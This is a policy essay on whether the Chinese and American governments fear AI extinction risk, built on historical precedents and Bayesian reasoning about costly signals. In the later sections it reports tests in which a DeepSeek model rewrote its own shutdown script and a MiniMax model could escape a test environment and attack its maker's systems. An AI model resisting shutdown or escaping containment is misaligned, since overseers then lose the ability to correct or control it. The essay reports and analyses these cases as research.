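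A self-interested offer can still be sincere. The leading country also has the most to tell others about AI's dangers, since they usually appear in its models first. America's lead can't fully explain its diplomacy, because its policy changed while it stayed ahead. The Biden administration sponsored a UN resolution on AI in 2024, and two years later Trump went to the UN to reject "globalist" control. The policy changed much more because of who was president than because of the gap between American and Chinese models. China offers no similar comparison, because it has had the same leader and has been behind throughout.

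## What does conduct with earlier dangerous technologies suggest?

Governments dealt with dangerous technologies long before AI, under many different leaders and from positions of both strength and weakness. For each of the six cases below, we ask what danger the leaders saw, what they would have given up by holding back, what they did, and whether AGI is similar enough for the case to be a useful guide.

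| Case | Danger that leaders saw | Cost of restraint | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Trinity test, 1945 | A burning atmosphere, which physicists had ruled out | Delay to a wartime weapon | Tested the bomb |
| Chinese nuclear weapons, from 1964 | Attack or blackmail by a superpower | Low for decades, then rising | Kept a small force, then expanded it quickly |
| Soviet biological weapons, after 1972 | Probably a secret American programme | High, if America was cheating | Signed a ban and broke it |
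| SARS and COVID-19 in China | An epidemic, and blame for it | Trade, careers and public confidence | Hid information, then acted forcefully |
| Gene-edited babies in China, 2018 | Harm to the children, and scandal | Almost nothing | Jailed the scientist and passed a law |
| Chinese climate policy | Drought, floods and crop failure | High in the 2000s, lower by 2020 | Refused limits, then promised carbon neutrality |

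### Restraint that cost little

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to use such weapons first. It kept no more than a few hundred warheads for over half a century, while the American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000. Yet Mao, who built this small arsenal, had told communist leaders in Moscow in 1957 that even if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. He may have been bluffing to make American threats look useless, but we still can't safely infer fear of catastrophe from restraint.

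Cost explains more about why China kept its nuclear arsenal small. China was poor, and its leaders thought that a few weapons able to survive an attack would deter one. They also stored most warheads apart from the missiles, which made a surprise Chinese attack harder and the promise not to use nuclear weapons first somewhat more credible.

China's nuclear restraint weakened when circumstances changed. In 2021 researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite images of northern China. The Pentagon estimates that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030. Beijing has not explained the build-up, but one likely reason is fear that American precision weapons and missile defences could together defeat a small force. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, also finds little sign of new restraint in China's official statements. A 2023 State Council document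 called nuclear war a "Sword of Damocles" over humanity, but proposed no arms limits, reductions or inspections.

If Chinese leaders see AGI as they once saw nuclear weapons, they may be content to have some AGI capability without having the most. That would fit the fast-follower strategy of Chinese companies. But if they came to believe that American AI could disarm them, China's recent nuclear build-up would be the better precedent.

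Restraint required even less sacrifice with human gene editing. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade implanting such embryos, but the guidelines themselves carried no criminal penalty. A court sent He to prison for three years for practising medicine illegally. In March 2021 a new criminal provision took effect that punishes implanting edited or cloned embryos with up to seven years in prison.

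The Chinese state can therefore ban a dangerous use of a technology within about two years of a scandal. However, He Jiankui had embarrassed the government and had no industry behind him, whereas officials want Alibaba and DeepSeek to succeed. The law also still allows scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory, because this doesn't endanger anyone outside it. A law that banned releasing dangerous AI but allowed research on it would be less reassuring, because a model might escape during testing.

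### Why Chinese climate policy changed

Climate policy is a more useful comparison, because cutting emissions threatened the growth the Party relies on. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese leaders came to believe in the danger of climate change and now act on it. He hopes they could come to treat large-scale AI risks the same way, even if they never expect AGI soon.

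For years, China resisted foreign demands to limit its emissions. Industry grew so fast in the 1980s and 1990s that peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%. China joined the international climate panel at its founding in 1988, but insisted that rich countries had caused the problem and should cut first. Some Chinese commentators spoke of a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold their country back, and others now describe Amodei's proposals in similar terms.

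Chan places the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China, and in 2006 they reported that it was already threatening ecosystems and food supplies. Chan thinks leaders then stopped seeing the climate as mostly somebody else's problem. He concludes that Beijing must likewise come to see AI safety as a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. If he is right, Amodei's essay, which appeared two weeks after Chan's piece, was a poor way to persuade the Chinese government.

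The dates fit Chan's explanation only loosely. Three years after the report, at the Copenhagen summit, China still refused to promise a peak in its emissions. In *Nine key moments that changed China’s mind about climate change*, Liu (2021) quotes the energy researcher Yang Fuqiang, who says Chinese leaders understood the risk by then but "resorted to delaying tactics" to protect a few more years of growth. The economist Hu Angang, who in 2009 called for China to commit to cuts, said he was the only Chinese scholar doing so publicly. A member of China's negotiating team attacked him for it.

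The cost was part of what changed over the next decade. Growth slowed after 2012, and Chinese companies became the world's main makers of solar panels. In January 2013 Beijing had its worst air pollution on record, with fine particles in some districts at more than 90 times the level the World Health Organization considered ideal. One children's hospital received over 7,000 patients in a day. The government declared war on smog that year, and in 2014 it promised that carbon emissions would peak around 2030.

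Before Xi promised carbon neutrality in September 2020, researchers told the leadership that it might cost 120 trillion yuan over 40 years, or 2 to 3% of GDP a year. According to the environmentalist Ma Jun, the leaders thought they could afford it. If the estimate had been 15%, they might have made a much weaker promise, even if they believed the danger was just as great.

Liu lists foreign pressure as one of three main reasons for the shift, along with Xi's personal determination and better economic conditions. Barack Obama spent part of a five-hour evening with Xi in 2014 negotiating the date of the peak. But Zou Ji, who coordinated the expert talks on the Chinese side, says pressure works only when it agrees with China's own goals. According to *Climate Change in China's Governance* (Wu, 2024), Xi said in 2023 that others would never influence the pace or method.

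### Does energy security explain the change?

China is the world's largest importer of oil and gas, so it would have reason to build electric cars and wind farms even if the climate were stable. Chan accepts this but argues that energy security can't be the whole explanation. China has plenty of coal, and a government that cared only about secure supplies would have no reason to move away from it or to cut emissions from steel and cement.

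In 2026, the war with Iran disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) found that Chinese oil use fell by 9% in the second quarter, while power stations burned 2.4% more coal. We would expect this from a country that puts security first, but coal burning rose largely because the grid wasted wind and solar power. Myllyvirta calculates that coal burning would otherwise have fallen.

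Decisions about future coal use are better evidence of what leaders want. China has 204 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity under construction. Xi said in 2021 that coal use would gradually fall between 2026 and 2030, but the government now aims only for a plateau. The head of the energy administration called coal China's "greatest source of confidence" in its energy supply (Patel and Liu 2026, *China Briefing 20 August 2026*). Coal causes about 80% of the country's emissions, so it is where energy security and climate goals conflict most directly, and leaders still often choose security.

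Chan's argument about coal also leaves out smog, which gave the government a reason to burn less coal unrelated to energy imports or global warming. *China's climate change policies*, which Williams wrote for an Australian think tank, named smog, energy demand and economic restructuring as the main drivers of those policies. Industry has since become a stronger motive. Neil Thomas writes in The Wire China that clean energy accounted for more than a third of Chinese economic growth in 2025, and that Beijing now cares more about dominating green technology than about cutting emissions soon.

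Some of China's conduct is still hard to explain without a belief in climate change. Power stations can filter out soot without reducing carbon dioxide, so clean air doesn't require carbon neutrality. In August 2026 the government published a rare national plan devoted to climate change. An analyst quoted in Carbon Brief's *What is in China’s new five-year plan for climate change?* said the plan had raised the issue to "an unprecedented strategic level". The same month, *Qiushi* printed a speech in which Xi described worsening floods, typhoons and droughts. The most plausible reading is that Chinese leaders believe in the danger, and that energy security, clean air and exports determine how fast they act on it.

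China's record on keeping promises is mixed. It aimed to cut carbon emissions per unit of GDP by 18% between 2021 and 2025. In *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Myllyvirta and Schäpe calculate a cut of only 12.4% from the official annual figures, which would mean that total emissions rose by about 13%. After officials changed the definition and revised past data, the new five-year plan reported a cut of 17.7%, which would mean a rise of only 6%. Myllyvirta and Schäpe say the new definition can't explain the whole difference, although a commentary in Dialogue Earth disputes their criticism and says China's pledges have not changed. A government that sets its own target and measures its own progress can report that it met the target when it didn't, and the same would be true of a national limit on AI.

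China may still do more for the climate than it has promised. Its emissions have been roughly flat since peaking in March 2024, and the International Energy Agency forecasts that they will fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). The United States has meanwhile left the Paris climate agreement, and Trump told the United Nations in 2025 that climate change was a "con job". If AI follows the same pattern, a Chinese commitment might be more modest than an American one but last longer.

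### What the climate case implies for AI

China found a way to reduce emissions with products its companies could sell. *An Accidental Climate Revolution* (Ding and Seligsohn, 2026) describes a lecture that Al Gore gave to 300 Chinese officials, executives and volunteers in Beijing in 2010. After each part of his slideshow about melting glaciers, nearly everyone asked what the solution was, and he had little to offer. Solar panels and batteries later became much of the solution. AI safety has a partial equivalent, since businesses will pay for agents that reliably follow instructions, but a slower pace of development is not something companies can export.

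Smog also gave the public an everyday reason to demand action. An AI learning to deceive its operators might cause no visible harm until it was too late to stop it. A serious accident with a Chinese model could have the same effect as the 2013 smog, but the most alarming incident so far involved an American company's agents.

The timing is more worrying, because Chinese emissions kept rising for 18 years after the 2006 report. Climate damage builds up gradually, so late action still helps, but a similar delay on AI would be too long if superintelligence arrives within a decade.

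Even a Chinese government convinced of AGI risk might not lead a slowdown. Ding quotes a former Chinese negotiator who said, "We Chinese prefer to be neither the leader nor the laggard". A government with that attitude might join a slowdown that others had started but would be unlikely to propose one.

### Secrecy and cheating

China's handling of SARS suggests how it might report an AI accident. SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. Officials in Beijing then hid cases in the city until a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, revealed the cover-up in April. The leadership dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor, and Beijing's official case count rose from 37 to 339. China later built an electronic system so that hospitals could report new diseases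 directly to the capital.

That system did not prevent the delays in Wuhan in 2020, and national as well as local officials kept information secret. On 14 January the head of the national health commission privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, as the Associated Press later reported from internal documents. The government told the public only six days later that the virus was spreading between people. When a Shanghai laboratory published the virus's genome without permission, officials closed the laboratory the next day for "rectification". Leaders can therefore take a danger seriously and still conceal it. This is discouraging for an AI incident channel that depends on prompt warnings.

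Democratic leaders play down dangers too. Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in February 2020 that the coronavirus was deadlier than flu, and in March that he had wanted to play it down to avoid panic. But American scientists could contradict him on television, while Chinese doctors risked punishment for speaking out.

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is the worst known case of cheating on a ban. Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on smallpox and plague. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

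The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so the Soviet government gave up little by signing it. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet bioweapons programme who later moved to America, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. Mutual suspicion can therefore make a ban fail even when one side is obeying it. Yet America lost little by keeping its promise, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that stopped developing AI while a rival continued would be similarly safe only if it had another way to protect itself from the rival's AI.

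Outsiders caught Chinese factories breaking a different international ban, on CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was producing it, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the gas to eastern China. Beijing cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Foreigners could measure the gas without China's permission, but air samples can't reveal a forbidden training run. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show what its chips are calculating.

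### The decision to go ahead at Trinity

The Trinity test of 16 July 1945 is the closest precedent for a government project that had to consider whether it might kill everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the air. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the fireball would lose energy far too fast for this to happen. The scientists thought there was no real risk, so the test doesn't show that American leaders gambled with human survival.

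According to an account published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, would have gone ahead only if the chance of disaster was below about three in a million. Hans Bethe denied that anyone had ever calculated such a probability. Some company heads have accepted a 10% risk of extinction from AI as plausible, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's reported limit.

The physicists could rely on well-understood laws, but even their successors made mistakes. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little. AI researchers have no comparable theory to rely on. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) therefore proposes that any American government project set risk thresholds in advance, require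 a positive case for safety before each new stage, and give an expert board the legal power to stop the project.

Such a board would need to guard against momentum as well as ignorance. Many scientists had joined the bomb project because they feared Hitler would build a bomb first. Nearly all of them kept working after Germany surrendered, two months before the first test. People can sincerely start a dangerous project because of a race and then continue it for other reasons.

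### How far these cases can take us

Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and people usually choose cases that support what they already believe. Someone who wants cooperation can cite climate policy, while someone who fears Chinese deception can cite COVID-19. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a government that quietly abandons a dangerous idea leaves little for historians to notice. Decisions made under Mao or by Soviet leaders may also be a poor guide to what Xi would do.

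AI also differs from all six in its commercial value to both rivals. Neither superpower expected to profit from selling anthrax, and no Chinese industry depended on editing babies' genes. Coal was profitable, but China could replace some of it with more profitable products. The AI system that might escape control may also be the one that writes a company's software and runs its factories. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces the Chinese state's confidence in technology to four decades in which the economy grew about a hundredfold, so giving up a profitable technology would go against much of what its leaders believe has worked.

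Tobacco is closer in this respect. China ratified the international tobacco control treaty in 2005, but its state monopoly still makes more than 40% of the world's cigarettes. But smoking mainly kills smokers and those around them, so a government can tolerate it without risking its own survival.

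## Can conduct reveal how much a state fears extinction?

The Chinese state sells cigarettes while its health officials warn that smoking kills, so nobody could work out from the sales figures what it believes about smoking. Foreign observers similarly struggle to judge how much Chinese or American leaders fear human extinction from AI, because they mostly see only what those leaders say and do.

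Economists infer what people value from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study consumers. If tea and coffee cost the same and a shopper always buys tea, an economist concludes that she prefers tea.

We can't infer preferences from choices when we don't know what the chooser believes. In *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences determine choices only in combination with beliefs. A shopper who loves tea but thinks the packet is poisoned will buy coffee. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman found the problem especially clear in game theory, where a player's choice also depends on what she expects the other players to do.

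Suppose a government lets a company go ahead with a huge training run after a worrying test. At least four kinds of government might do this:

- one that thinks the chance of losing control is tiny
- one that thinks the chance is high but cares little about what happens after its leaders are gone
- one that dreads extinction but expects its rival to press on, and also fears defeat
- one that would like to stop the company but has no legal power to do so

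Restraint can be just as ambiguous. MiniMax says persistent limits on computing power made it harder to train its new model, M4, and that a shortage of fast memory was one of the main constraints. If the company had trained a smaller model instead, we could not have told whether it did so out of caution or because of these limits.

In the payoff model used earlier, a state facing a restrained rival races if the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by how many points worse catastrophe is than winning, is less than 30. Suppose one government puts the risk at 15% and catastrophe at 300 points below winning. The product is 45, so it holds back. Another government thinks catastrophe is seven times as bad, at 2,100 points below winning, but puts the risk at only 1%. The product is 21, so it races, even though it fears extinction more in the sense of thinking it worse.

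A state's choice depends on both its beliefs and its values, and many combinations of the two would produce the same choice. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that beliefs and preferences are real even though nobody can observe them directly, much like electrons. If they are right, a state's beliefs and values are there to be discovered, but we need evidence that separates the two. For example, we could look at whether a government's conduct changes after an alarming accident that leaves its rivalry with the other country unchanged.

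### How much should each piece of evidence count?

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose we start with a 30% chance that a country's leadership is worried about extinction, meaning that it would give up substantial AI progress to reduce the risk. Out of 1,000 such leaderships, 300 would be worried and 700 would not. If 90% of the worried leaderships and 70% of the others issue public warnings, 270 worried leaderships and 490 unworried ones will do so. A leadership that issues a warning therefore has a 270 in 760 chance of being worried, or about 36%, up from 30%.

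The same calculation works for other evidence. Each row of the table starts again from 30%.

| What we observe | Probability if the leadership weighs the risk heavily | Probability if it does not | Our 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| Low spending on computing power, under chip controls | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| A delay to a leading model, at real cost | 30% | 3% | 81% |
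| No such delay | 70% | 97% | 24% |

The delay is strong evidence of fear because a leadership that wasn't worried would rarely order one. Low spending tells us almost nothing, since a shortage of chips would keep it low whether or not the leadership was afraid. Agreeing to a dialogue, as both governments did in September, is weak evidence, like the public warnings, because neither step required giving up much.

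Chinese officials repeat phrases that Xi has already used, so ten speeches may contain little more information than one. Counting them as ten independent warnings would wrongly raise the 30% to about 84%, higher than a delay that disadvantaged the state would raise it.

The result also depends on how likely an unworried leadership is to delay a model for other reasons. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that officials had discussed limiting overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to protect national security and keep control of the technology. If motives like these made an unworried leadership 15% likely to order a delay, instead of 3%, seeing a delay would raise our estimate of the chance that the leadership is worried to only 46%.

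A costly signal is an act that only a worried leadership would consider worthwhile. CSET distinguishes four kinds. A government can stake its reputation on a public promise, pay at once for something like a testing centre, accept continuing costs such as long-term monitoring of chips, or pay in advance and recover some of the money if it behaves well.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how America could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It finds that making an immediate sacrifice is a poor way to do this. An aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked before its AI is ready, so it would make the same sacrifice. Similarly, a government that only wanted its rival to slow down might fund a safety institute without fearing extinction. Sacrificing AI progress is a more convincing signal, since that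 is what a government bent on winning least wants to give up.

A signal can sometimes be informative even if the state sacrifices little to send it. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), which is about willingness to fight, finds that a state needs to sacrifice only a little if it commits in advance to how it will signal. For example, if a law required officials to publish every failed test for loss of control, we could learn a lot from a routine notice.

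### Is China's caution free?

A common argument is that China sacrifices nothing by being cautious because it is behind. This holds for much of the evidence of Chinese caution. Chinese leaders can praise restraint without giving up a training run that they lack the chips for. A slower American pace would also help China catch up, so calls for caution may serve its interests even if its leaders think the danger is imaginary.

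But caution that requires no sacrifice may still be sincere, just as a man with no money may be telling the truth when he says he would never gamble. We should infer little from such caution, so our estimate should stay near 30% instead of falling.

Some kinds of caution have drawbacks even for a country that is behind. A Chinese company that withholds its best model may lose customers to Chinese competitors that publish theirs. If Beijing ordered an industry-wide delay, China would fall further behind.

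The argument also implies that Beijing should have been eager to propose a slowdown on its own terms, since one would hold America back without harming China. It hasn't, which suggests that officials think slowing down would harm China in some way, or that they don't trust America to keep its side of a bargain.

We can test the argument better if Chinese models reach the frontier. If officials then stop talking about loss of control and relax their rules, their earlier caution probably involved little sacrifice. It probably involved more if they instead tighten the rules as the sacrifice grows.

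### Would China act if it believed the warnings?

Others argue that if China's leaders thought AI would probably kill everyone by 2030, they would surely do something drastic, so the lack of a delay that required real sacrifice is evidence against such a belief. In the example, this evidence lowers our probability that they hold it from 30% to 24%. Five separate missed opportunities for such a delay would lower it to about 8%.

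However, the five opportunities would not provide separate evidence if one reason explained every refusal. A leadership that was worried about extinction but expected America to press on regardless might decline to delay a model every time. We would then learn little from its fifth refusal that we hadn't learned from the first.

A leader may also believe that catastrophe is possible but unlikely. One who saw a 1% chance of it within 20 years might order monitoring and emergency plans, as Xi has, without stopping any model. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans interpret every accident and mathematical breakthrough as a sign that AGI is approaching, whereas China's political leaders judge new evidence without already believing that it is. If he is right, their inaction probably comes more from a low estimate of the risk than from indifference to human survival. That would be good news,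 because an accident or a convincing experiment could quickly change their estimate.

We might not see China act, either. Beijing could tell a company to delay a model as quietly as it discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips.

### Do the American laboratories mean what they say?

American laboratories warn of extinction and build advanced AI anyway, so many people conclude that they don't mean it. Suspicion is reasonable, because a warning makes a product sound powerful and new rules might protect the companies that are already ahead. If a company thought its work had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and could remove that danger by closing, it would be monstrous to continue.

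No company can remove the danger by itself. Suppose a company thinks the chance of extinction is 10% if it keeps working and 12% if it closes, because a less careful rival would take its place. It should then continue even if it cares only about human survival. But a company that cared only about profit could give the same reason for continuing, so we shouldn't give that reason much weight.

The companies' conduct when safety slows them down is better evidence. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic has also postponed a training run. These decisions are hard to explain if the warnings are only marketing. Still, a pause of a few days would do OpenAI little harm, and a company could describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure.

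Chinese and Western companies should be judged by the same standard. DeepSeek now has a policy on loss of control and is still trying to build AGI, so anyone who dismisses Anthropic's fears because it keeps building advanced AI should also dismiss DeepSeek's.

### Does refusing to slow down show indifference?

Both governments rejected the proposals to slow down, and neither has shown it would give up much to reduce the risk. The refusals are weak evidence that neither cares, though some people take them as proof. A worried government would often refuse too if it doubted that its rival would comply. Suppose a worried government would refuse 90% of the time and an unworried one 98%. If we initially put the chance that a government is worried at 30%, a refusal would lower our estimate only to about 28%.

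When Trump refused, he denied the danger itself. Beijing also refused, but it objected to Amodei's motives without denying the danger, and *Qiushi* has since warned of it.

Rendall and colleagues suggest another explanation: policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Their government might care a great deal about human survival and still refuse to slow AI development. A serious enough accident could change their minds, though perhaps too late.

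### Whose fear are we measuring?

A state's leaders can act as a group in a way that doesn't match what most of them believe. Suppose three officials must decide whether to halt a training run, and each will vote to halt it only if they think the danger is serious and a halt would help.

| Official | Is the danger serious? | Would a halt help? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Halt |
| B | Yes | No | Continue |
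| C | No | Yes | Continue |

Two of the three think the danger is serious, and two think a halt would help, yet they vote two to one to continue. An outsider who saw only the decision might conclude that the group wasn't worried.

It is harder to infer a real government's fears from its conduct because its parts have different jobs and information. In China, Xi has called for measures against loss of control, Chen Yixin's security ministry looks mainly for enemies, and the Cyberspace Administration can stop a public release. Sheehan and Singer treat the 2025 version of China's safety framework as the views of technical experts and policy advisers, so it is weaker evidence of what the Politburo thinks. In America, the president dismisses warnings that some company heads take seriously. CSET also notes that companies' incentives may differ from those of their home countries.

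A single company can make a country look more reckless than most of its companies are. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. If nine companies held back a dangerous model and a tenth released a similar one, foreigners would see a country that had released a dangerous model.

A state's fears can change when its leaders change. Patell and Guest point out that standard theories of signalling assume a state's intentions stay fixed, although officials are replaced and can change their minds. If one president ordered a costly delay, we would therefore learn little about the next president's fears.

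A state therefore lacks the single weighting of extinction that a person might have. We can still use the phrase to describe how a government's decisions tend to turn out, but the weighting may vary with the decision. Beijing might be strict about public releases and lax about research inside companies. The 81% in the worked example applies only to whoever ordered the delay, so if MiniMax delayed a model on its own initiative, we would learn about MiniMax but very little about Xi.

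### Which acts would tell us more?

Four acts would be good evidence of fear in either country, provided that we could rule out other motives.

| Act | Another possible motive | What would make it more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a training run | Lack of chips, money or data | The developer could have continued, and it publishes the test result that made it stop |
| Accepting inspection | A chance to see the rival's data centres | The state opens its most advanced sites first |
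| Restricting open weights after a dangerous test | Keeping technology from foreigners | The limits also apply to users at home |
| Funding safety work at the expense of capability | Prestige or diplomacy | The funding continues even when the country's models fall behind |

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken the first of these steps, at least briefly, but neither government has ordered a halt. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June did not stop the company from training others.

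Agreeing to inspection would be especially informative because a state would have to reveal some of its secrets. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to check the advanced systems it knew about and make sure there were no hidden ones. The second task might require inspectors to track large amounts of computing power across the country. A government that opened only one showcase data centre would reveal much less, so we would learn little about its fears.

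DeepSeek has come closest to a rule for restricting open weights. On 3 December it published a policy that covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that it counts deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals as parts of loss of control. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones separately in each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains:

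1. If the model is weaker than the best open model, DeepSeek can publish its weights after the usual safety tests.
2. If it matches or beats the best open model, it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval.
3. If it reaches the level of the world's best models, DeepSeek must also document a sufficient margin of safety before publishing the weights.

About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The 12-page policy probably took longer than a week to write, so the test may not have prompted it. But DeepSeek will now test models without those guardrails before publishing their weights, because people who download a model don't get the guardrails.

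DeepSeek's policy limits the release of models but not their training. It could be costly, since Liang Wenfeng told investors that the company would not keep its strongest model for itself. For now the policy is only a promise, and an internal committee will decide how to apply it.

Comparing a new model with existing ones is a sensible way to judge hacking risk, because a criminal could already use the best existing open model. The comparison is less useful for loss of control, since each new model that resists shutdown adds a separate danger.

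MiniMax has gone further by restricting some abilities in the public version of its M4 model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a *Global Times* article, reports that M4 could break some published encryption schemes, escape a test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company will still offer the restricted abilities to a few Chinese research institutions. Limiting access in this way reduces the chance of misuse, but it also keeps a valuable technology in Chinese hands. We therefore can't tell how much MiniMax fears losing control of the model, which could escape from a Chinese institute as easily as from a foreign one.

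State limits on open models would be ambiguous for the same reason. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) concluded that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. A later proposal for export controls showed that Beijing could cut off the supply, according to *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026). If Beijing stopped only foreigners from downloading a model, it would probably be guarding an asset. But if it also kept the model from Chinese companies and the PLA, fear of the model itself would be a much better explanation.

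Safety spending is easiest to compare as a share of each developer's resources. MiniMax says that reinforcement learning and evaluation together use 30–40% of its research and development computing power, but this figure doesn't separate safety tests from other work. A company with few chips that used 10% of them to test whether its models resist shutdown would sacrifice more than a rich rival that used 2%, even if the rival used more chips in total.
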